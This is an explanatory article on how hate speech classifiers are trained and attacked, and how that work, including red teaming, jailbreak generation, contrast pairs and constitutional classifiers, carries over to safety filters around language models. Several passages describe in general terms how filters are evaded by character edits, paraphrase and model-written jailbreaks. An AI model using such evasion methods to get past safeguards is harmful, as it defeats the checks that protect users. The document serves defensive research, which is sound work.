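# What adversarial training of hate speech classifiers teaches about safety filters for language models

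## How text filters are trained, attacked and placed around a language model

A text filter is a program that checks text and either allows or blocks it. Social media companies have long used filters to find hate speech, which is abuse aimed at people for characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Companies that develop large language models, the systems that write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use filters too, for instance to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. People try to get past both kinds of filter. Hate speech researchers responded by inviting attacks, keeping the ones that worked and training the next filter on them, and language model developers now do much the same. People disagree about how far the lessons from hate speech filters apply to the newer ones, and much of the dispute depends on details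 of how the filters work.

### From labelled text to a decision

The core of a filter is a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a class, such as hate speech. Developers usually start with a language model that has learned the general patterns of a language from a large body of text. They add a small layer that outputs one number per class, then fine-tune the model, meaning they continue training it on labeled examples. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) started with a model called RoBERTa and 468,928 entries from eleven existing English datasets, 22% of them hateful or toxic.

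During fine-tuning the output layer turns its numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The penalty for each example, its loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that puts 0.9 on the right answer incurs a loss of about 0.11; one that puts 0.1 on it incurs 2.30, so confident errors cost the most. Omar and Mohaisen (2022), in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, write the goal for a hate speech classifier as

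$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(h_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a text, $y_i$ its label, $h_\theta$ the classifier with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. Training changes the weights little by little until the average loss over the $m$ examples is low.

The classifier still produces only a score. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google, leaves it to publishers to decide how to use its scores. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes publishers using them to help moderators, give feedback to commenters or let readers hide comments. (Google will keep the service running until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) A toxicity score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic, not that the comment is very toxic. To act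 on scores automatically, someone has to choose a threshold. A safety filter consists of a classifier, a threshold and an action to take when a score passes that threshold, such as blocking the text. In a GitHub discussion of a similar classifier, one reply suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 and adjusting it for the user's tolerance of each kind of error.

Those errors are the false alarm, a harmless text that the filter flags, and the miss, a harmful text that it lets through. Raising the threshold exchanges false alarms for misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are harmful:

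| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 88 | 12 | 200 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 58% |

At the lowest threshold, the filter wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages, but more than 90% of its flags are wrong because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one. Real traffic is often similarly imbalanced.

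Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publicly made such a trade-off. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes. Over the following months it raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some that erred too often and added layers of review. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which the company attributed partly to more sharing and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. A quarter later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) described a rise in the same category as "a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes". Because Meta changed several things at once, these figures don't isolate the effect of raising the thresholds.

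The error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives wrongful removals as less than 0.1% of all content on the two platforms, which sounds far better than one or two removals in ten. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume*, a company that acts on more content makes more mistakes even if the share of correct actions stays the same.

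Changing a classifier's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier. One way to try to build one is adversarial training, which means training a classifier on inputs made or chosen because they fool it or a similar model.

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on text as it happens to arrive, and attackers do not send average text. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who were working on image recognition, put the attacker inside the formula:

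$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes open to the attacker. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss $L$ the most. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over inputs drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum is the defence, which chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise this average. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two. It holds the classifier fixed while searching for a damaging change to each example, updates the weights on the changed examples, and then attacks the updated classifier.

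With images, $\mathcal{S}$ is simple to define. No pixel may change by more than a small amount, so the altered picture looks the same to a person and keeps its label. Pixel values are also continuous, so the attacker can compute a gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. The attacker takes a step in that direction, moves the result back into the permitted range if it falls outside, and repeats.

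In return, the defender gets a guarantee that if the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack from $\mathcal{S}$ succeeds. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. Getting the loss that low is hard even for pictures. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks tested, but only 46% on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs.

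Hate speech researchers adopted the formula almost unchanged. Omar and Mohaisen use it, and so do Zhang et al., in *Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection*, who typically limit $\delta$ by its numerical size. The notation is easy to carry over from pictures to sentences, but the criteria for what belongs in $\mathcal{S}$ are not.

### What counts as a small change to a sentence

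The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) identifies two obstacles to adversarial attacks on text, both of which arise because text comes in discrete units. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two words or sentences, and an attacker cannot follow a gradient from one word to the next as with pixels. A common way around the gradient problem is to leave the words unchanged and shift the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent them in the model. But a shifted vector need not correspond to any word, and *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) warns that shifting all the vectors in a text may invert its true label. One remedy is to allow shifts only in the direction of neighbouring words.

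Measuring distance is the more fundamental problem. For example, a hypothetical filter that flags hostility towards gardeners might receive the sentence "Gardeners are not welcome here."

- "Gardeners are not wellcome here" adds one letter. The sentence is as hostile as before, so the correct label stays the same. If the filter now lets it through, the edit is an evasion.
- "Gardeners are now welcome here" replaces one letter. The hostility has gone and the correct label flips. Together with the original it forms a contrast pair: two nearly identical texts with opposite labels.
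- "We would rather anyone who gardens stayed away" shares hardly a word with the original and has the same label.

Suppose a developer defines $\mathcal{S}$ as all single-character edits. The set then includes the friendly sentence, and because $y$ in the formula never changes, adversarial training would teach the filter to label a welcome to gardeners as hostile. The set also leaves out the polite request to stay away, which should be in it. $\mathcal{S}$ therefore has to be defined by meaning, which a person or another model has to judge.

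Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) made the same point in general terms in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Two different strings of text can always be told apart, so researchers must say what a valid edit preserves. They proposed four constraints, which attackers may need in different combinations: the edit keeps the meaning, keeps the grammar, stays close to the original in its characters, and does not look tampered with. They then checked two well-known programs that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier errs. In one film review, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Human judges rated whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70, both below the researchers' pass mark of 4.

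When Morris and colleagues tightened the checks on meaning and grammar, the success rate of one of the programs fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of its apparent successes had depended on the looser checks. Training a classifier on the program's original examples also lowered the classifier's accuracy, but training it on examples made under the stricter checks did not.

Contrast pairs are nearly identical texts with different labels. Training on them teaches a classifier which small differences matter, whereas training on evasions with their original labels teaches it which to ignore. Contrast pairs therefore discourage the classifier from treating every mention of a group as hateful. Vidgen and colleagues had annotators write thousands of these pairs, in some cases by changing only the target of an attack, for example to "the local council".

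### Where the attacks come from

The easiest way to produce adversarial examples is automatic perturbation, in which a program makes small edits to a text. It can alter characters, swap synonyms, insert or remove words, or paraphrase whole sentences. Zhang et al. found that edits to characters often harm hate speech detection more than edits to words. In Omar and Mohaisen's experiments, automatic attacks cut one classifier's accuracy on a hate speech dataset from 89.12% to 13.36%. That drop overstates the classifier's weakness if the edits changed the correct labels of some posts. To reduce this risk, Omar and Mohaisen followed Morris and colleagues in tightening the checks on meaning and grammar when they generated adversarial examples.

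Human attackers with a model in the loop are slower than automated attacks but less constrained. A person writes a text, immediately sees how the classifier scored it, and tries again. Other people then check that the label is right. Nobody has to write a formula for $\mathcal{S}$, because the attacker and the checkers judge the meaning themselves, and an attack can be an entirely new text. The work is also expensive and unpleasant. Vidgen and colleagues employed 20 trained annotators over four rounds and had to look after their welfare. Developers of language models call their version red teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a system fail so that they can measure and repair the failures. A red teamer usually looks for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards.

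Language models can also write the attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give a model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and ask it for new attacks. They generate much of the remaining training data in a similar way, from a "constitution" of written rules that list harmful and harmless content. Researchers call examples synthetic data when they are written by a language model rather than collected from users. Labeling them takes almost no extra work because the developer knows which rule prompted each text, and there is no obvious limit to how many a model can write. But the model bases its attacks on techniques that somebody has already described.

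The harmless half of a constitution serves a similar purpose to contrast pairs. The constitution behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter with publicly available weights, pairs each harmful behaviour with related legitimate contexts, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion.

### The data flywheel

Developers seldom stop at one round. Engineers call the repeated version a data flywheel, a cycle in which failures found in testing or use become training data for the next version:

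1. Write down what the filter should flag and what it should leave alone.
2. Collect or generate examples of both, and label them.
3. Train the classifier and choose a threshold.
4. Let people or programs attack the filter, and gather complaints from users.
5. Check each reported failure, and sort the misses from the false alarms.
6. Correct the rules where they were unclear, add the failures to the training data, and retrain.
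7. Test the new version on old failures, on ordinary traffic and on held-out attacks, which are attacks of a kind kept out of training. Then return to step 4.

Anthropic went through most of this cycle in the summer of 2026, after releasing Claude Fable 5 with a filter that stopped almost every question about biology. Over several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff consulted experts, rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses in detail, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, the filter then intervened in biology conversations about 85% less often. False alarms prompted this round of retraining. Complaints probably reveal more false alarms than misses, since a user with a blocked homework question has a reason to write in and a successful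 attacker doesn't. Red teams would then have to find most of the misses.

### Where the filter sits

Developers can place a filter at several points around a language model. An input filter checks the user's prompt and can block it before the model generates any text, but it has to predict from the prompt what the answer would contain.

An output filter checks a chatbot's answer, which the user sees while it is still being written. Sharma and colleagues therefore train their output classifier to predict, after each token (a word or piece of a word), whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if the score passes the threshold at any token, so a long harmless answer has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If the classifier detects harm late, the user has already seen the beginning of the answer.

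An exchange classifier judges a model's answer together with the conversation that led to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adopted this design after finding that some answers look harmless without the question. Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so they put a less demanding one in front. In one version, it passed about 10% of traffic to the stronger classifier, which made the decision. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because a flag only sends the exchange to the stronger one. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, in which a small detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes suspicious cases to a second model.

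Systems also differ in what they do after a filter flags something. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that for the current Fable models, up to Fable 5.2, a flagged request in biology or cybersecurity may go to a less capable Claude model, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked outright. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is much higher than one exchange in 2,000, though a session can hold many exchanges and these filters cover more subjects.

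Screening posts on a platform differs from filtering conversations with a language model. A post is complete when the classifier scores it. If the filter misses a harmful post, a reader may report it, and Meta has relied more on such reports for less severe violations since January 2025. If the filter wrongly removes a post, the author can appeal and Meta can restore it. A conversation with a language model usually has no other reader who might report a miss. The text the filter most needs to catch is written by the model during the conversation, and the filter must decide in the time the model takes to produce its next words.

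Researchers and developers can draw conflicting lessons from the hate speech work. One view is that repeated attack and retraining works because each round removes weaknesses and makes the next one harder to find. Sceptics reply that filters learn mainly the attacks their developers showed them and remain vulnerable to those nobody thought to include. Others hold that guarding a language model is a different problem, so success or failure with hateful posts is weak evidence of whether a filter can keep a capable model from giving dangerous help.

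## The case that repeated attack and retraining works

Supporters of repeated attack and retraining point to a weakness in ordinary training data. Hateful posts are rare, so researchers often gather them by searching social media for keywords. A classifier trained on these posts can score well just by learning which words hateful posts tend to contain. It then misses hostility phrased without those words and flags harmless posts that use them. Attackers look for these errors, and retraining on what they find should fix the easy ones. If it does, attackers should succeed less often in each round, and the classifier should also improve on texts the attackers had no part in writing, both of which hate speech researchers have measured.

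### Three rounds with crowdworkers

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran an early trial on offensive chat messages, a broader category than hate speech. They first trained a classifier on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, a tenth of them offensive. They then asked paid online workers to write messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger but that the classifier would label acceptable. Workers played for five points, with two attempts at each, and saw how the classifier had labeled each attempt. After collecting 1,000 messages that fooled the classifier, the researchers retrained it and started again. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one.

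The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of individual messages that got through fell from 74.3% to 31.1% and then 18.3%. The attacks also changed. By the third round, only 1.2% contained profanity, and 9.8% contained the word "not", up from 5.8% in the first.

The retrained classifiers had also simply seen more data, which might have helped whatever its source. To check, Dinan and colleagues collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat and trained a second set of classifiers on those. They compared the two by F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct, $P$, with the share of offensive messages caught, $R$:

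$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A classifier has to do well on both to get a high F1. After three batches of new data each, the scores out of 100 were:

| Test messages | Classifier trained on ordinary messages | Classifier trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from round 1 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Attacks from round 2 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Attacks from round 3 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 88.0 | 83.7 |
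| Wikipedia comments | 82.1 | 78.0 |

The classifier trained on attacks outperformed the one trained on additional ordinary data by 10 points on the first round's attacks and by 46 on the third's, so additional ordinary data was no substitute for attacks. The classifier trained on attacks did about four points worse on ordinary material.

The comparison favors the attack-trained classifier, because its training messages came from the same three rounds as the test attacks. New attacks on the finished classifier would be a harder test. Dinan and colleagues ran one, but with a different task in which workers wrote the next line of a conversation and the classifier judged that line alone. The average score rose back to 2.89, because a reply that is harmless by itself can be cruel in context. Retraining helped most when the new classifier was also given the conversation. Its F1 on these replies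 was 66.4, compared with 59.0 for a version given only the reply.

### Four rounds with trained annotators

Vidgen and colleagues applied the method to hate speech on a much larger scale. Between September 2020 and January 2021, their 20 annotators wrote 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The annotators had training, daily meetings and feedback after each round. They tried to write hateful texts that the classifier would miss and harmless ones that it would flag, whereas Dinan and colleagues' workers had tried only for misses. After each round, the researchers retrained a RoBERTa model on the new entries and all the earlier data.

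The instructions to annotators changed each round. In the first round, annotators made up their own texts, using the classifier's live predictions as a guide. In the second, they received prompts describing 10 kinds of hateful text and 12 kinds of harmless text, mostly ones that earlier research had found difficult for classifiers. In the third, they drew on real hateful websites and altered whatever they borrowed. In the fourth, each annotator concentrated on one target group, studied the forums where people abuse it, and looked for difficult harmless texts, such as neutral discussions of the group. From the second round on, half of the entries were edited versions of the other half, forming contrast pairs.

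| Round | Entries | Share that fooled the classifier | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(The running text of *Learning from the Worst* swaps the hateful and harmless figures for rounds 1 and 4. The figures above follow its table, which must be right: round 1 had 7,197 hateful and 3,960 harmless entries, and with the rates the other way round the total would be 59.1%.)

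The main result is that three retrainings cut the classifier's failure rate on the annotators' entries from 54.7% to 27.7%. The original classifier was trained on eleven existing datasets. Some of the first drop may come from a change in procedure. In round 1 the annotators saw the classifier's prediction for everything they wrote, but from round 2 on they wrote the edited half of the entries without that feedback.

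Almost nothing changed between rounds 3 and 4, and all of the improvement after round 2 came from harmless entries. False alarms fell from 38.9% to 23.7%, while misses rose from 29.7% to 35.1% and then fell to 31.7%.

The miss rate may have risen because the hateful entries became subtler. Implicit abuse, which Vidgen and colleagues call animosity, grew from 15% of hateful entries in round 2 to 29% in round 4, and the classifiers missed it far more often than open insults or threats. If we correct for this by applying each round's miss rates to round 2's mix of types, the overall miss rate goes from 29.7% in round 2 to 32.2% in round 3 and 28.8% in round 4. The correction removes the rise but leaves almost no improvement. The classifiers missed 18.4% of threats, the most blatant type, in round 2 and 18.3% in round 4.

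Vidgen and colleagues offer another explanation, that the annotators were getting better at fooling the classifier. If so, a steady error rate would still mean the classifier had improved. This explanation is plausible, although ten of the 20 annotators joined only for the final four weeks and so had less practice. The error rate can't show whether it is right, because the annotators and the classifier changed at the same time.

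### Holding the attacks fixed

The researchers also held out a tenth of each round's entries as a test set and ran every version of the classifier on all four sets. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets only | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
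| Plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The last column is the study's best evidence that repeated attack and retraining works. None of these four classifiers had trained on round 4, so none had the advantage of familiar material. If anything, the comparison is unfair to the final classifier, because the annotators wrote that round's original entries to fool it, but it still beat the first classifier by 15 points.

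The same column also shows that the gain came almost entirely from one round. Adding the round 1 entries did not improve performance on round 4, adding round 2 improved it by 14 points, and adding round 3 improved it by about one. Round 2 introduced the prompts and the contrast pairs, and the researchers gave its entries a hundred times their normal weight in training. They also tried giving the round 3 entries extra weight, but the normal weight worked best. These results support training on attacks more firmly than they support repeating the process, because one well-designed batch may have produced most of the gain.

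The results on the round 1 test set support the same conclusion. The score doubled from 44.8 to 90.2 after a single retraining, then barely changed. The classifier learned very quickly to handle the kind of attack in its newest data. The same retraining also raised the score on the round 2 test set from 54.4 to 66.1, but it did not improve scores on the sets from rounds 3 and 4, when annotators were drawing on real hateful websites.

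### A test that the annotators did not write

All of these test sets came from the project's own annotators, so Vidgen and colleagues used HateCheck as an outside check. Its design comes from software engineering, where testers check one function of a program at a time. To build it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. From this they listed 59 abilities that a good classifier should have, then kept 29 that they could test with short English texts whose labels were undisputed. They dropped humour, for instance, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

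Eighteen of the 29 tests consist of hateful texts, and each covers one form of hate, such as direct threats, slurs or hate phrased as a question. The other eleven consist of harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as people quoting a hateful remark to condemn it, swearing aimed at nobody, and insults to objects. Most of the texts come from templates with a gap that the researchers filled with each of seven groups in turn, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. A classifier that protects some groups better than others will therefore get different scores on otherwise identical sentences.

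Five trained annotators then labelled each text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, Röttger and colleagues removed the text and all others made from the same template. That left 3,728 texts, 69% of them hateful.

Because of that imbalance, a program that flagged everything would score 69%. Two classifiers that Röttger and colleagues trained on popular hate speech datasets scored lower, at 63% and 60%. Google's Perspective scored 77%. Vidgen and colleagues' first classifier scored 60%. Their last scored 95% and was about equally accurate on hateful and harmless texts.

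Vidgen and colleagues warn that this result may overstate the improvement. Their round 2 prompts directed annotators to many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests for, which is unsurprising given that Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem worked on both projects. The annotators' entries include 21 that match a HateCheck text if capitals and punctuation are ignored, but these make up 0.05% of the dataset, far too little to explain a 35-point gain. A more serious possibility is that the prompts led annotators to write entries that trained the classifier on the kinds of cases HateCheck contains.

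The results after round 1 help to estimate the size of this effect, because no annotator had yet seen a prompt. The classifier trained on round 1 but not round 2 correctly labelled 91% of HateCheck's hateful texts and 67% of its harmless ones, or about 83% overall. So roughly two thirds of the gain came before the prompts existed. Coaching might account for much of the remaining third, which was largely a drop in false alarms.

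The largest gain also came from different rounds on the two tests, round 1 on HateCheck and round 2 on the round 4 test set. This is probably because HateCheck is easier. Its texts average nine words and their meaning is plain. It was also designed to expose faults, and a good score reveals only "the absence of a particular weakness", as the HateCheck paper puts it. The final classifier got 95% on HateCheck and a macro F1 of 76 on the entries people had written to defeat it.

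### Repeating the experiment with emoji and in German

If the method works in general, other researchers should be able to use it on weaknesses that the first project did not address. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) continued from the end of the fourth round. Its starting classifier was trained on the eleven original datasets and all four rounds, and it scored 96% on HateCheck. Ten annotators then attacked it for three weeks with texts containing emoji, which were scarce in its training data.

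More than 60% of their original entries fooled the classifier, a higher share than in Vidgen and colleagues' first round, which tested a classifier with no adversarial training. The share dropped by 24 percentage points after the first week's entries were added to the training data, and by one more point after the second week's were added.

Scores on a fixed set of emoji texts followed the same pattern. F1 rose from 49 to 77 after the first retraining, which used about 2,000 new examples, and stayed at about 76 after the next two. On the older text-only test sets, F1 fell from 85 to 84, so the classifier improved on emoji without getting much worse on plain text. Kirk and colleagues also built a separate test of 3,930 emoji texts, modeled on HateCheck. Accuracy on that test rose from 78% to 88% after one round, then fell to 87%.

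This result is encouraging for supporters of the method because people found a serious weakness and repaired much of it with a week of writing and one retraining, with little downside. But four rounds of attack had evidently not prepared the classifier for emoji, and its high HateCheck score had not revealed the problem. By the last week the annotators had moved on to irony and mockery, and the classifier still misclassified more than a third of their entries.

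Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, tried the method in German on a small budget. Seven annotators worked 30 hours each, and two more joined for the last round. To make those hours go further, the researchers gave them a different kind of help in each round after the first:

1. The annotators invented attacks freely.
2. They checked machine translations of Vidgen and colleagues' English entries that the German classifier had got wrong, and wrote new texts inspired by them.
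3. The researchers ran the classifier on a million newspaper sentences, reasoning that newspapers print very little hate speech. It flagged 8,056. The annotators reviewed the ones it was most confident about, and of the 3,227 that entered the dataset only 48 were hateful.
4. The annotators wrote contrast pairs for texts that the classifier had got wrong or was unsure about.

The result was GAHD, a dataset of 10,996 examples. When annotators entered texts of their own, they fooled the classifier 41.3% of the time in round 1, 34.5% in round 2 and 31.3% in round 4. The last two figures come from fewer than 200 texts each, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance, but the fall since round 1 is probably real. On GAHD's own test set, macro F1 rose from 62 to 82. Many texts are in that set because an earlier version of the classifier got them wrong, which lowers the starting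 score. The gain was similar on the German version of HateCheck, which is better evidence. As in the English project, the earlier rounds helped more than the later ones. Performance on ordinary web data fell slightly.

Goldzycher and colleagues then ran an experiment that partly explains why several rounds might work better than one. They added just 800 examples, drawn either from a single round or from all four, to the original training data. The original classifier had got 76.8% of the German HateCheck right.

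| Examples added | Change in HateCheck accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 800 from round 1 | +2.8 |
| 800 from round 2 | +1.2 |
| 800 from round 3 | −2.1 |
| 800 from round 4 | +1.3 |
| 800 from all four rounds | +9.8 |
| All 7,701 training examples | +12.2 |

A mixture of 800 examples achieved four fifths of what the full set did, and no single round came close. Variety apparently mattered much more than quantity. Balance may explain part of the effect, since round 2 was mostly hateful and round 3 almost entirely harmless, and training on either alone pushes a classifier towards one answer. Even so, the experiment suggests that a new round is worth running when it uses a new way of finding failures. That would also fit Vidgen and colleagues' results, where the largest gain on later attacks followed the biggest change in instructions.

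### Whether more rounds would help

Supporters can respond to the plateau by pointing out that three or four rounds is very few. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a controlled comparison over 20 rounds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers collected training data in three ways: with no model to beat, with a model that stayed the same, and with a model that they updated after every round. The data collected without a model was more useful in the short term. Over many rounds the adversarial data overtook it, most clearly when the model was updated. The adversarial examples also brought larger improvements in the later rounds.

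That is the opposite of what happened with hate speech, where the first rounds brought most of the benefit. The studies differ in too many ways to say why, but one difference is the baseline. The 20-round study compared adversarial data with the same amount of ordinary data, while most of the hate speech results compare a classifier with its own earlier version. A classifier whose gains shrink with each round can still outperform one trained on the same amount of ordinary data. For offensive language, only Dinan and colleagues made that comparison, and their attack-trained classifiers handled attacks better from the first round onwards.

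Nobody seems to have run a comparably long series on hate speech. In 2024 Goldzycher and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers that had applied the method to hate speech, one by Vidgen and colleagues and one by Kirk and colleagues. The two papers cover seven rounds in total, and the last three were about emoji. One reason is the expense. Another, according to Kirk and colleagues, is that annotators can run out of ideas and begin to write unrealistic or easy texts, which would produce a plateau even if the classifier still had many weaknesses.

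More recent work has tended to train on attacks in a single step. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested two older kinds of classifier, BERT and RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, adding adversarial examples to the training data raised accuracy under attack by 45 percentage points for BERT and 59 for RoBERTa. On a second dataset, of online comments, the same training lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 6 and 11 points. Switching off a few of the classifier's internal components protected it about as well and lowered that accuracy by less than one point. So training on attacks can still produce very large gains, but it isn't always the defence that best preserves accuracy on unaltered text.

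Researchers also still use what the earlier rounds produced. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) evaluates moderation models on both Vidgen and colleagues' entries and HateCheck, and *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) uses HateCheck to audit four current language models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. *Hatevolution* (2025), a study of how classifiers cope as hateful language changes, includes the classifiers from all four of Vidgen and colleagues' rounds. It cautions that this kind of training increases the risk of unrealistic data. One difference from a real platform is the share of hateful content. More than half of Vidgen and colleagues' entries are hateful, while Schneider and Goldzycher (2024), in *Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection*, put the share among real messages at 1–4%. A classifier's lower error rate against determined annotators is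 therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms it would raise among ordinary users.

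## How the method passed into Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and similar filters

Hateful text was even rarer on OpenAI's own services than on social media. About 0.17% of texts in random samples of its traffic were hateful, so an annotator would have to read some 59,000 of them to find a hundred. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built a classifier despite this. The paper cites both Dinan and colleagues and Vidgen and colleagues as evidence that training on attacks works. OpenAI's classifier and the filters that followed it borrowed a good deal from that hate speech research, but they kept its categories and paired examples more faithfully than its repeated rounds of attack.

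### Finding rare cases in real traffic

OpenAI's classifier covered five main categories: hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Within hate, Markov and colleagues separated threats and calls for violence from derogatory stereotypes. They instructed annotators not to mark neutral mentions of a group, or hateful remarks quoted for commentary, as hateful. HateCheck tests whether classifiers wrongly flag these two kinds of text.

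Annotators followed written instructions, and OpenAI held regular sessions to settle borderline cases. For each category, its auditors checked ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. They chose these over a random sample because nearly all the texts were harmless, so even a careless annotator would have agreed with the auditors almost every time. The researchers also periodically split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They audited a sample of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all of these texts.

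To find rare cases, OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the texts that people label next. It drew texts from user traffic in three ways:

- at random, so that some of the data still resembled ordinary use
- from texts that scored above a threshold, which were probably harmful
- from texts that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

The researchers started one experiment with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 texts from real traffic, chose about 2,000 for labelling and retrained the model. About 40% of the texts chosen this way were undesired in some respect, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. Hateful texts made up 3.09% of the first group and 0.17% of the second, or roughly 62 and three texts in a batch of 2,000.

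This method follows the hate speech researchers' cycle but uses user traffic in place of hired attackers. It is cheaper, and the texts are realistic because they come from real users. But harmful texts that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, which are the ones an attacker looks for, can enter the cycle only through the random sample, where they are hardest to find.

OpenAI therefore also had staff attack each new version before release. They found that the classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of tweets. It also overreacted to some words for ethnic groups. A separate check showed that the phrase "all immigrants" could trigger a hate label by itself. The training data contained 21 examples with that phrase, all from HateCheck, and 17 of them were hateful. HateCheck was designed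 to expose reliance on keywords, but training on its examples taught the classifier to rely on this phrase.

To fix this, Markov and colleagues used templates to make a large set of contrasting sentences. Each template applied an insulting adjective to a subject, which was either a group of people or an object such as a blanket. The first kind of sentence is hateful and the second isn't, so neither the adjective nor the name of the group is enough to decide the label. With templates, they could produce in bulk the kind of contrast pairs that Vidgen and colleagues' annotators had written by hand.

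The last problem was the gap between public data and live data. Public examples were mostly short and came from places like Wikipedia and Twitter, whereas OpenAI's users sent much longer texts, often with worked examples for the model to imitate. The researchers tried a technique called domain adversarial training. Despite the name, nobody attacks the classifier. One part of the model turns each text into a list of numbers, a second part classifies it, and a third part, the critic, tries to tell from the numbers whether the text came from public data or from live traffic. Training solves

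$$\min_{\theta_z,\theta_c}\Big\{L_c+\lambda\max_{\theta_d}L_d\Big\}$$

where $L_c$ is the ordinary classification loss, $L_d$ is the difference between the critic's average output on the two sources, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. The critic's weights $\theta_d$ change to make the difference large, while the weights $\theta_z$ that produce the numbers change to make it small. If this succeeds, the classifier has to rely on features that look alike in both sources. The live texts need no labels.

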